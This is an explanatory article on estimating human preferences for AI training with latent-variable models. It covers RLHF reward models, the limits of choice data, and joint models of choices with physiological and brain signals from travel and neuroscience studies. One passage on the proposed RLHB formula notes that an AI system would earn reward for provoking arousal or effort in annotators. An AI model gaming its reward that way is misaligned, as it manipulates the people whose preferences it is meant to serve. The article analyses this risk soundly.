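# Inferring human preferences from behaviour and physiological signals with latent-variable models

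## Why choices alone leave preferences uncertain

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody can record directly and that a statistical model infers from its effects. Psychologists, for example, estimate intelligence from scores on many tests. Preferences are similar. How much a person values one thing over another shows in what they choose, how long they take to choose, and possibly the activity of their brain, eyes, skin and heart as they decide. Each of these is imperfect evidence of the preference. A model that ties them all to one hidden preference might estimate it better than any one of them could alone, and developers might then use the estimate as a training signal for AI systems.

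Developers train AI systems on estimates of human preferences, but they derive those estimates almost entirely from choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the predominant way to align large language models, or make them behave as people want.

### How a reward model learns from choices

RLHF starts from comparisons because people find it hard to score the quality of a paragraph but fairly easy to pick the better of two. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this work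 was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for that task by hand.

The comparisons go into a reward model, a neural network that gives every output a score. For language models, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a layer that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs A and B have utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the person judging them, the probability that the person picks A is

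$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Equal utilities give a probability of 50 per cent, a utility difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose the network scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5. The formula predicts that the labeler picks A 62 per cent of the time. If the labeler picked A, the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.62, about 0.47, and the training step pushes the two scores further apart. If the labeler picked B, the loss is about 0.97, and the step pulls the scores together, with repeated steps eventually reversing their order. After many thousands of steps, the developers train the AI system itself to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

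Christiano and colleagues called the reward "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". RLHF is therefore already a latent-variable model, but its only evidence about the reward is those judgments.

### What the choices leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two utilities. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so choices cannot determine the zero point, and developers pick one for convenience. The developers of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shifted the scores so that example answers from their labelers averaged zero. This shift does not affect which of several outputs an AI system picks as best, because that depends only on the differences.

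The scale of utility causes more trouble. People do not choose consistently, and the formula has a fixed amount of inconsistency built in. Writing that amount as a noise scale $s$ makes the assumption visible:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/s}}$$

A labeler who picks A over B 88 per cent of the time may have a utility difference of 2 and a noise scale $s$ of 1, or a utility difference of 4 and a noise scale of 2, since both ratios are 2. No number of further choices between A and B can distinguish the two cases. A reward model sets $s$ to 1, so it returns a difference of 2 either way.

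If the noise were the same for everyone and for every question, the scale of the inferred preferences would just be a choice of units, like feet or metres. It matters when the noise varies. Suppose a labeler compares jokes and also compares pieces of medical advice. She cares twice as much about getting good medical advice but finds it twice as hard to judge, so she picks the better item 88 per cent of the time in both cases. A reward model trained on her choices assigns the same difference to both. An AI system that had to trade the quality of one against the other would then give too little weight to medical advice, and the error could not be detected from the choice data alone.

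*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a similar proof. Two people agree on the better response to every prompt but weight the prompts differently. One AI system does better on the first prompt and a rival does better on the second, so the two people disagree about which system is better overall. Because their comparisons are identical, a procedure that uses only which response won must recommend the same system to both, which is the wrong system for one of them.

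The proof concerns only rankings, but choice frequencies also contain information about the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a larger utility difference pushes the choice probability closer to 0 or 1. However, the inferred strength depends on the assumed noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since labelers can make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, an 88 per cent choice rate implies a utility difference of about 2.5, compared with 2 without it.

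In practice, estimating a choice rate also requires repeated choices. When each pair appears in the data only once, a flexible network can keep lowering its loss by raising the winner's score. In the general-chat experiments of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), the reward models ended training with an average loss below 0.04, which corresponds to a typical fitted probability above 96 per cent for the recorded choice. The size of such score differences probably doesn't reflect only how strongly the labelers felt; it must also depend on how long the training ran. Because the scale differs arbitrarily from one reward model to the next, the experimenters divided the differences by the spread of each model's scores before comparing models. The scale also matters in the final stage of RLHF, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for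 straying from the original behaviour.

Standard reward models assume that all labelers share a single reward function, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption. Even with unlimited behavioural data, an analyst also cannot separate what people want from how they err without assuming something about the errors.

### Adding a second measurement

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives an everyday example of how the same action can come from different preferences. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna.

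Suppose now that a camera also recorded how long Ben looked at the anchovies and how long he looked at the tuna beside them. His preference for one over the other is the latent variable. The choice is one indicator of it, meaning an observed measurement that depends on the latent variable plus error, and the looking time is another. A measurement equation states how an indicator depends on the latent variable. For the looking time it might be

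$$\text{extra looking time} = a + \lambda\,(u_A-u_B) + \text{error}$$

Here $a$ is a baseline and $\lambda$ is the loading, which measures how strongly looking time responds to the utility difference. With a baseline of zero and a loading of half a second per unit of utility, a utility difference of 2 predicts one extra second of looking and a difference of 4 predicts two. The two explanations of the 88 per cent choice rate now predict different looking times, and data from a few dozen shopping trips might be enough to distinguish them.

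This works only if the analyst knows the loading or can assume that it is the same across the people and situations being compared. If Ben's loading were a quarter of a second, a difference of 4 would also predict one extra second, so the ambiguity would return. Gaze also depends on nuisance factors, which are states or influences other than preference. For example, Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* that people may look at content because it is conspicuous or outrageous, and a bright label would have that effect on Ben. Some errors don't affect any indicator. If Ben misread the label, he may look at the can for as long as someone who loves anchovies would. De Font-Reaulx suggests using background knowledge in that case. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies has reason to think he made a mistake.

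A joint model estimates the preference from all the indicators together and treats the choice as one fallible indicator among them. Most existing systems use a simpler decoder, a classifier trained to predict an explicit rating or event from a recorded signal. A decoder can spare people the effort of giving ratings, but its training takes those ratings as the truth, so it can't show whether people systematically misreport what they value.

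### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the joint model are old. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a general mental ability from the correlations among pupils' marks and test results. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, developed around models in which many indicators share one hidden cause. In 1927 another psychologist, Louis Thurstone, proposed that people's comparisons reveal positions on a hidden scale. In Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 version, each item has a positive latent strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two items' combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that writing the strength as $e^{u}$ yields the formula that reward models use. Elo ratings apply the same idea to chess players, using games instead of judgments.

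Economists reached similar equations by studying choices. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden modelled travellers as choosing the transport option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a part the analyst can predict and a random part the analyst cannot see. RLHF descends from these models of choice much more than from Spearman's. It also uses a hidden scale, but it omits Spearman's practice of measuring one hidden quantity in several ways.

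### The signals on offer

Response time costs almost nothing to record, while a brain scanner is expensive and requires the person to lie still. The table covers the range between them. Its entries for the three brain recordings draw on the ratings in Donoso (2026), *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The other entries are standard physiology, and the times are approximate.

| Signal | What it records | Time resolution | Practical burden |
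|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Delay between question and answer | Milliseconds, but one value per choice | A computer clock |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point and for how long | Tens of milliseconds or finer | Eye tracker or camera, with calibration |
| Pupil | Diameter of the pupil | About a second | Eye tracker and steady lighting |
| Skin conductance | Sweat-gland activity | Response starts one to three seconds after the event | Electrodes on the hand or a wristband; sensitive to movement |
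| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | A few seconds | Chest strap or watch; sensitive to movement |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at the scalp from activity in the cortex | High, in milliseconds | Wearable and cheap; noisy, with poor localisation |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygenation near the brain's surface, by light | Medium | Wearable, at medium cost; misses deep regions |
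| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygenation across the whole brain | Low, about a second per image | Costly fixed scanner; the person must lie still |

fMRI is better suited than fNIRS or EEG to measuring activity deep in the brain. Several of the regions that neuroscientists associate with value lie deep in the brain or on its underside, where fNIRS cannot reach and EEG gives at best an indirect measurement. But fMRI and fNIRS both measure blood oxygenation, which changes several seconds after neural activity does, so it is hard to link a response to a particular word in a text.

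### What proponents hope for

Well before anyone set out the idea at length, people on internet forums hoped that such signals could teach AI systems what humans value. An early essay, *WBE and DRL*, suggested using eye tracking, EEG and fMRI as side data to guide neural networks, though it aimed to imitate human brains in general, not to learn preferences. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (lisathiergart and Norman, 2023) reported on a two-hour meeting where 16 researchers and specialists listed ways neurotechnology might help with alignment. One of their six groups of ideas was to create a reward signal using brain-computer interfaces, which pass brain signals to a computer. The participants expected the most useful technologies to be the least feasible and the slowest to arrive.

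A commenter on the workshop report proposed the much cheaper approach of collecting a coarse signal of fear or disgust from many people, perhaps with simple EEG or skin conductance at the wrist. The commenter suggested that this might be more trustworthy than the now common practice of letting one AI system grade another, and that existing technology would allow a direct test, but did not report one. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* (2023), from another workshop group, lists a lack of testable hypotheses and experiments among the field's limitations.

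In the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, one commenter asked for an explanation of how the interfaces would help, and objected that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI system to aim at anything at all, however much it knows about human values. This is a serious objection to brain data as a full solution, but it has less force against the more modest use of brain data to make reward models more accurate, since anyone who trains a system on a reward model has a reason to want that accuracy.

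Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, has written the most developed of these proposals. Let $B$ be everything that happens in a person's brain, $A$ the person's observable actions, and $B^*$ the approximation of $B$ that recordings give. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so $A$ is a partial projection of $B$. Donoso hypothesizes that $B^*$ contains parts of $B$ that are absent from $A$, such as hesitation, effort or the value of an option the person did not take.

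Brain recordings could plausibly reduce the uncertainty that choices leave, because a single comparison yields one bit and a recording yields far more. But it is unclear how much of the extra information concerns preference, and whether anyone can separate it from the noise. A fair test would also compare the recordings with choices supplemented by response times or ten-point ratings. If either supplied the same missing information, the headset would add cost but little information about preference.

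For training, Donoso proposes reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), in which annotators judge outputs while a device records their brain activity. The AI system would then maximise the average, over its prompts and outputs, of

$$R+\alpha V-\beta D$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward model's score for an output, $D$ measures how far the system has moved from the reference system, and $\beta$ weights the usual penalty for that movement. The new term, $V$, is a number from a value-related brain signal, weighted by $\alpha$. Since training generates outputs that no annotator has seen, a second model would usually have to predict $V$ from earlier recordings.

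Donoso states that the paper does not aim to show that any specific algorithm works, and how much brain data RLHB would need is unknown. The paper mentions one recent EEG experiment on image generation as possible early evidence for the general approach, but that experiment did not test RLHB.

The formula also differs from a joint latent-variable model, which would infer a hidden preference that explains both the brain signal and the choices. The formula instead adds the signal to the reward. If arousal or effort moves the signal, the AI system earns reward for producing arousal or effort, in proportion to an $\alpha$ that the developer picks. Another option in the same paper is closer to a joint model because it trains the reward function to predict both brain signals and explicit ratings.

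## Joint models of choices and bodily signals

Travel behaviour researchers have fitted joint models of choices and other measurements for more than two decades, using the integrated choice and latent variable (ICLV) model, which some call the hybrid choice model. *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (2025) calls it the gold standard for studying how attitudes relate to behaviour, and traces it to work by McFadden in 1986 and by Joan Walker and Moshe Ben-Akiva around 2002.

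The indicators in these models are usually survey answers. A typical question, in *Modelling Latent Travel Behaviour Characteristics with Generative Machine Learning* (2018), is how important safety is when choosing to travel by train. More recently, a few groups have added skin conductance, heart rate, gaze or EEG. Their models are probably the closest thing to a reward model fitted jointly to choices and bodily signals.

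### The model step by step

Suppose a commuter drove to work yesterday with a skin-conductance sensor on her hand. Today she can drive again or take the bus. The latent variable, $z$, is the stress she felt on yesterday's drive. One equation relates the stress to recorded circumstances:

$$z=\gamma w+\eta$$

Here $w$ might be traffic density, $\gamma$ is the effect of traffic on stress, and $\eta$ covers everything else that made the drive more or less stressful for her. Analysts usually give $\eta$ a normal distribution and fix its variance at 1, because a hidden quantity such as stress has no natural units.

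The choice equations give each option a utility:

$$u_{\text{car}}=\beta x_{\text{car}}+\omega z+\varepsilon_{\text{car}},\qquad u_{\text{bus}}=\beta x_{\text{bus}}+\varepsilon_{\text{bus}}$$

The $x$ terms are recorded attributes such as cost and travel time, $\beta$ is the weight she puts on them, and each $\varepsilon$ is the random part, as in McFadden's models. The coefficient $\omega$ is the effect of yesterday's stress on the appeal of driving, and is negative if stress makes driving less appealing to her. For any given level of stress, the usual assumption about the random parts again gives the Bradley-Terry formula for two options, and its extension, the multinomial logit model, for three or more.

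Each signal has a measurement equation like the one for Ben's looking time:

$$I_k=a_k+\lambda_k z+e_k$$

$I_k$ is the reading, $a_k$ a baseline, $\lambda_k$ the loading and $e_k$ the error. The likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to everything recorded about her, combines all three parts:

$$L=\int P(\text{choice}\mid z)\;\prod_k f(I_k\mid z)\;p(z\mid w)\,dz$$

For each possible level of stress, the formula multiplies the probability of her choice, the probability of each reading, and the probability of that much stress in that traffic. Nobody knows how stressed she was, so the integral adds up this product over every possible level. Multiplying the probabilities assumes conditional independence, meaning that the choice and the signals are unrelated once the stress is fixed.

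The integral generally has no exact solution. *Microtransit adoption in the wake of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), which fitted an ICLV model to commuters' choices, used the standard method of approximating it with random draws. The computer draws many values of $\eta$, calculates the product inside the integral for each one, and takes the average. It then adjusts all the coefficients together to make the averages for the whole sample as high as possible. This requires a lot of computation if stress can change during the trip, because every moment adds a latent variable and another integral. A two-hour recording could require hundreds of each. Analysts therefore usually reduce each recording to a few summaries, such as its mean and maximum.

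### What the model returns for one person

Fitting gives estimates of the coefficients for the population. To learn about one commuter, the analyst applies Bayes' rule, which weights each level of stress by how well it explains her choice and her readings:

$$p(z\mid \text{choice},I,w)\;\propto\;P(\text{choice}\mid z)\,\prod_k f(I_k\mid z)\,p(z\mid w)$$

The result is a best estimate of her stress and a range of plausible levels. Multiplying these by $\omega$ and adding the effect of cost and time gives a best estimate and a plausible range for the utility she gets from the car.

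Suppose stress follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the analyst knows nothing about the traffic. One signal has a correlation of $\rho$ with stress. After seeing the signal, the analyst is left with a variance of

$$1-\rho^2$$

A signal with a correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the variance by 25 per cent, and one with a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by only 4 per cent. If the commuter's reading is two standard deviations above average, the first signal implies that her stress was 1 standard deviation above average, give or take 0.87. The second implies 0.4, give or take 0.98, which is hardly better than no signal.

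If the car and the bus are equally attractive at average stress and $\omega$ is −0.7, the model gives her a 50 per cent chance of driving when it has no signal. The high reading lowers that to about 34 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 44 per cent if it is 0.2. If she drives anyway, that choice lowers the estimate of her stress a little.

Eight weak signals, each with a correlation of 0.2, together reduce the variance as much as one signal with a correlation of 0.5, provided their errors are independent. This condition is hard to meet with sensors on the same body, because a warm room or a fast walk can disturb several at once.

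A developer can also compare a signal with one more choice. In most ICLV models the latent variable is a state or an attitude that affects utility. For a reward model, a developer could instead make the utility difference between two options the latent variable, with choices and signals as its indicators. If that difference follows a standard normal distribution and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a single choice cuts its variance by about 17 per cent. A signal with a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance somewhat more than an extra comparison does, and a signal with a correlation of 0.2 cuts it about a quarter as much. An extra comparison needs no sensor, although someone who is asked the same question again may only repeat a remembered answer.

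### Indicator or input

An ICLV model treats the signal as a consequence of the hidden state. Many researchers do something simpler and put the signal straight into the choice equation, as though it were an attribute like cost:

$$u_{\text{car}}=\beta x_{\text{car}}+\theta\,(\text{skin conductance})+\varepsilon_{\text{car}}$$

Hancock and Choudhury (2023), in *Utilising physiological data for augmenting travel choice models*, reviewed both approaches and found that gaze research more often used the signals as inputs. One model they describe sets the probability of choosing an option equal to the share of time the person spent looking at it. Another predicts which box of eggs a shopper will pick, with a weight on price that depends on that shopper's brain response to prices.

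Using a bodily signal as an input to a choice model is wrong when the signal is a noisy measure of the state that affects choices. If skin conductance and stress are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient on skin conductance will be roughly half the true effect of stress. A better sensor would change the coefficient even if the people stayed the same. *Beyond utility* (Hancock, Hess and Choudhury, 2025) describes it as widely established that physiological inputs can bias a choice model's results.

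Using signals as inputs also makes prediction harder, because the model needs a reading for every new case. An ICLV model needs the signals only for fitting, and can then predict choices from attributes and circumstances alone. A reward model that used signals as inputs would need a second model to supply them, as Donoso's proposal does.

The case for treating a signal as an input is stronger when the signal records part of the decision itself. For example, someone who never looked at a price probably didn't weigh it. Even here, Krucien and colleagues preferred to treat gaze as an indicator in their 2017 study of health choices, which Hancock and Choudhury discuss, because people may look at something without thinking about it. They had trouble finding anything that predicted who would look where, and the equation for the latent variable in their final model contained only an error term.

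The indicator approach assumes that, apart from the latent variable, anything that affects the signal is unrelated to the choice, and it fails when this is false. On a hot day, commuters sweat more and may also prefer an air-conditioned car. An analyst who leaves temperature out of the model could wrongly conclude that stress makes people want to drive. If temperature was recorded, adding it to both the measurement equation and the choice equation can correct this, but there will usually be other nuisance factors that nobody recorded.

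*A methodological framework to incorporate psychophysiological indicators into transportation modeling*, by Castro, Guevara and Jimenez-Molina, simulates travellers whose choices depend on unrecorded events during the trip, such as crowding. When these events were correlated with recorded attributes, an ordinary choice model overestimated the weight on one attribute by 64 per cent. Adding a simulated bodily signal reduced the errors to 3 per cent or less, but this result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Apart from random noise, the signal responded only to events that affected utility, so no nuisance factor could distort the estimates. The framework also describes the signal as an indicator, but the simulation used it as an input to avoid the integrals that an indicator would require.

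### Joint models of brain and behaviour

Cognitive scientists arrived at joint models by a different route. In 2013 the psychologist Brandon Turner and colleagues proposed connecting a model of behaviour and a model of brain data through their parameters. The behavioural model explains a person's choices and response times with parameters $\theta$. These might come from a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. The brain model explains the recordings with its own parameters $\delta$, such as the strength of the response in one region. A joint distribution connects the two:

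$$(\theta,\delta)\sim N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between the two sets of parameters, and the analyst estimates it with the rest of the model. Brain data can then sharpen the estimates of the behavioural parameters, and vice versa. If one kind of data is missing for a person, the model can predict it from the other. The arithmetic is the same as in the commuter example. If a brain parameter and a behavioural parameter have a correlation of 0.5, knowing one exactly cuts the variance of the other by 25 per cent.

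An ICLV model assumes that a hidden state causes the signals, whereas a Turner-type model assumes only that two sets of parameters are correlated. The weaker assumption is less likely to be wrong, but it supports fewer conclusions. If the correlations come from comparing different people, they don't show that a change in one person's brain signal accompanies a change in what that person wants.

Later versions replace the simple equations with neural networks. *Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Physiological Signals* (Vo, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a small set of latent variables and reconstructs the data from them. Three of its latent variables are drift-diffusion parameters, and another 32 describe the remaining EEG activity. Most brain activity during a decision is unrelated to the decision, and without the 32 extra variables, the three parameters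 might be fitted to that activity too. The network can also generate an EEG recording from a choice and a response time.

Vo reports results for four people who judged whether a striped pattern was coarse or fine. That task has a correct answer, so the latent variables describe how well people processed what they saw. Preferences have no correct answer, and it is unclear whether the same network would separate the value of an option from other factors, such as the effort of thinking about it.

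### The travel studies from Chile

The University of Chile has a wristband that records skin conductance, heart rate, heart rate variation (how much the time between beats varies), skin temperature and movement. Barría, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Relating emotions, psychophysiological indicators*, collected signals from 44 engineering students who travelled around Santiago for two and a half hours on various kinds of public transport, including an autonomous vehicle. They modelled the students' reported emotions as a function of the signals and the surroundings. This model is close to a decoder because it predicts the reports.

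In a second analysis of the same 44 travellers, *Identifying instant utility (latent emotion) triggers using psychophysiological indicators*, Henríquez-Jara, Guevara and Jiménez used a latent-variable model. The latent variable was "instant utility", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for how good or bad a moment feels. In this model, the reported emotion and the four bodily signals were all fallible indicators of instant utility. One version used reports of valence (how pleasant the emotion was) and another used reports of arousal (how activated the person felt).

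| Signal | Average loading on valence | Average loading on arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.65, significant | 0.56, significant |
| Heart rate | 0.19, not significant | 0.37, significant |
| Skin temperature | −0.75, significant | −0.19, not significant |
| Heart rate variation | 0.06, not significant | −0.17, significant |

Skin conductance rose with both pleasantness and agitation, so a high reading alone cannot distinguish a pleasant moment from an agitated one. Skin temperature looks more promising as a measure of pleasantness. But these are averages, and some individuals' loadings had the opposite sign. For someone whose sign is unknown, a falling skin temperature could mean that the trip is getting better or worse.

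The study did not model any travel choices, so it cannot show whether the signals help to predict them. *An Experience-Based Choice Model (EBCM)* (2025) adds a model of choice, in which people remember how past trips felt and choose accordingly, but tests it only on simulated data and numerical examples.

In *Modelling the effect of travel experiences in modal choice using virtual reality*, a joint project of the University of Chile and the University of Leeds, Henríquez-Jara, Hancock and colleagues (2025) did collect choices, and used a laboratory skin-conductance sensor instead of the wristband. Participants chose a way to travel from a table of costs and times, experienced the trip through a headset, and then said whether they would rather have chosen differently. They repeated this four times in each of three waves. The latent variable was stress during the trip, which could affect the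 appeal of the same option in the next choice, as in the commuter example. Its indicators were three summaries of the skin-conductance recording and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71 | 50 | 45 |
| Options | Car, bus, ride-hailing | Car, autonomous vehicle, shared autonomous vehicle | Air taxi, hyperloop, train |
| Skin-conductance loadings | 0.35 to 0.42, all significant | 0.36 to 0.45, all significant | 0.79 to 0.99, all significant |
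| Loading of satisfaction rating | −0.13, not significant | 0.17, not significant | 0.16, not significant |
| Choice fit without stress | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Choice fit with stress | 0.10 as published, 0.01 recalculated | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The fit figures are adjusted rho-squared values for the choices people made before each trip. A value of 0 means the model does no better than random guessing, after a penalty for the number of coefficients, and 1 would be a perfect fit.

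The improvement in the first wave appears to be a mistake. Judging by the published log-likelihoods, the model without stress covers 277 choices and the model with stress covers 251. Dividing the second model's result by the random-guessing figure for 277 choices reproduces the published 0.10, while the correct figure for 251 choices gives 0.01. Adding stress did not noticeably improve the fit in any wave. The comparison also uses the choices the models were fitted to, which normally favours the larger model.

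The significant loadings are weaker evidence than they look, because all three summaries come from one sensor and would correlate whatever was making people sweat. The satisfaction rating, the only indicator from another source, had no clear relationship with the latent variable. Stress and dissatisfaction are different, but a developer who wants to measure preferences would hope to find them related.

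Stress seemed to put people off driving. The estimated effect on choosing the car again was −0.68 in the first wave and −0.45 in the second, though neither estimate is quite significant on the usual two-sided test. A simpler version of the model gave a clearer effect in the first wave. But driving was also the only option for which participants had to use a steering wheel and pedals, so "stress" in this model may partly be physical effort. In the third wave nobody had to steer, and no way of travelling significantly raised latent stress. Henríquez-Jara and colleagues acknowledge that the result for driving could be an artefact of the experiment.

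### Does the latent variable earn its place?

It is not surprising that the signals failed to improve the fit. Akshay Vij and Joan Walker pointed out in 2016 that, for any ICLV model, there is a choice model without indicators that fits the choices at least as well. Substituting the equation for stress into the utility of the car shows why:

$$u_{\text{car}}=\beta x_{\text{car}}+(\omega\gamma)\,w+(\omega\eta+\varepsilon_{\text{car}})$$

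With the latent variable gone, this is an ordinary choice model with traffic as an extra attribute and a slightly more complicated random part. The analyst can fit it without sensor data. Its coefficients are fitted only to the choices, whereas those of the ICLV model must also fit the skin conductance. In the second wave of the virtual-reality study, the log-likelihood of the choices was −151.45 without stress and −151.43 with it.

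Vij and Walker still see uses for the indicators. The model without them estimates only the product $\omega\gamma$, the total effect of traffic through stress. If that effect is small, the model cannot distinguish between traffic causing little stress and people not minding the stress. Indicators can separate these explanations if the measurement equations are right. They can also make estimates more precise. When Henríquez-Jara, Guevara and Jiménez removed the bodily signals from their Santiago model, none of the environmental variables, such as noise and brightness, remained significant.

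This reply is fairly convincing for reward models, because signals were added mainly to learn what choices leave open, such as the strength of a preference, rather than to fit choices better. But developers then lose their most convenient test. If two models predict choices equally well, developers need other evidence to show that one of them has measured the preferences better.

In 2014, Caspar Chorus and Maarten Kroesen raised a different doubt about using these models to decide policy. Suppose researchers fit an ICLV model and find that people who like trains travel by train more often. This doesn't show that a campaign to make trains more likeable would attract passengers, because people may have come to like trains by riding them. Most of the data also compare different people at one moment, so they don't show whether a person would travel differently if their attitude changed.

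One answer is to follow the same people over time. In the virtual-reality study, the stress came before the next choice, so that choice cannot have caused it. This solves only part of the problem, because participants still chose their own trips, and people who pick the car may differ in other ways. Assigning trips at random would be more convincing. Henríquez-Jara and colleagues recommend that future experiments include unexpected events, which would at least keep participants from choosing their own stress.

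Someone who only wants to measure existing preferences could set the causal question aside. That is harder to justify when an AI system is trained on the estimate, because the system's outputs may change the states that the signals measure.

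## When the data determine the hidden preference

A joint model returns an estimate of the hidden preference even when the data cannot determine it. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether an analyst who knew the exact distribution of everything observed could work out the parameters. If she could not, a larger sample would not help.

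Identifying a hidden preference from choices and bodily signals requires a convention for the zero and unit of the latent variable, enough indicators, conditional independence of those indicators given the preference, and some restriction on the shape of the measurement equations. Researchers can choose the convention freely, but the other conditions are assumptions about people and sensors, any of which can be false.

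### Choosing a zero and a unit

Suppose a listener hears many songs, and $z$ is how much she values each one compared with silence. Her skin conductance follows the usual measurement equation:

$$I=a+\lambda z+e$$

The predicted readings stay the same if every $z$ goes up by 10 and the baseline $a$ goes down by $10\lambda$, or if every $z$ doubles and the loading $\lambda$ halves. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis Part Two* (2022), a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, shows more generally that multiplying all the loadings by a number $c$ and dividing the variance of the latent variable by $c^2$ changes none of the covariances between indicators.

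Analysts therefore pick a zero, usually the average song, and then a unit. *Identification* (Kenny, 2012), a guide for social scientists, gives the usual options for the unit. Setting one loading to 1 gives $z$ the units of that indicator, and setting the variance of $z$ to 1 puts it in standard deviations. Neither affects the ratio of two loadings or an indicator's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from $z$ rather than error. The data also leave the sign open, since reversing the signs of $z$ and every loading fits them equally well. Choices settle the sign if people are more likely to choose what they value more.

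A theorem that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959 might seem to make choices more informative than this. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, restate it: under Luce's conditions, choice probabilities fix utilities up to an additive constant, which leaves no freedom in the unit. But the utilities in the theorem are already divided by the noise scale $s$. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues separate the two in their own model, where the noise depends on the time $t$ that a person has to decide:

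$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{u_A-u_B}{s(t)}+(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

Each $\alpha$ is an initial bias towards an option, perhaps from memory. Suppose someone picks A 60 per cent of the time with no time to think (log-odds of 0.4) and 88 per cent of the time with ten seconds (log-odds of 2). The difference of 1.6 comes from her utilities, so varying the deadline separates preference from bias. However, this method gives the utility difference only as a multiple of the noise at ten seconds. With unlimited time, the person in this model always picks the better option, so her choices contain no information about how strongly she prefers it.

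### The three-indicator case

The analyst now has three indicators of the listener's preference for each song: a choice, skin conductance and heart rate. Real choices are usually yes or no, but this example treats the choice as a continuous index of utility, something like the highest price she would pay for the song, so that the covariance arithmetic is exact. With yes-or-no choices, the analyst must first estimate how the underlying index correlates with the signals, which takes a further assumption about the noise. All three indicators and the latent variable have a variance of 1.

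If the errors are independent of each other and of $z$, the covariance of two indicators is the product of their loadings. With only the choice index and skin conductance, the analyst has one covariance, say 0.42, and two unknown loadings. The loadings could be 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.84 and 0.5, or any other pair with that product.

Heart rate adds one unknown loading and two covariances:

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2=0.42,\qquad \lambda_1\lambda_3=0.35,\qquad \lambda_2\lambda_3=0.30$$

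Here 1 is the choice index, 2 is skin conductance and 3 is heart rate. Multiplying the covariances that involve the choice index and dividing by the remaining one leaves only the loading of the choice index:

$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{0.42\times0.35}{0.30}=0.49$$

So $\lambda_1$ is 0.7, and the same method gives 0.6 for skin conductance and 0.5 for heart rate. The choice index alone leaves 51 per cent of the variance in the preference unexplained, while all three indicators together leave 35 per cent. The analyst has learned how reliable each indicator is without observing the preference or assuming that any indicator is correct, which a decoder trained on the choices could not do.

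According to the University of Toronto's *Rules for Parameter Identifiability*, a model with more parameters than equations for its variances and covariances can be identified at a few exceptional parameter values at best. In a model with a single latent variable whose variance is 1, each indicator has two parameters, a loading and an error variance.

| Indicators | Variances and covariances | Unknowns | Result |
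|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Loadings undetermined |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Loadings determined, with nothing left to test |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | Loadings determined, with two constraints to test |

Outside knowledge can replace a missing indicator. Kenny allows two indicators if the analyst assumes that their loadings are equal, and even one if its error variance is known. A developer who had measured the noise in people's choices by repeating questions could enter that figure in the model, and would then need only one bodily signal to find that signal's loading. But people who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are.

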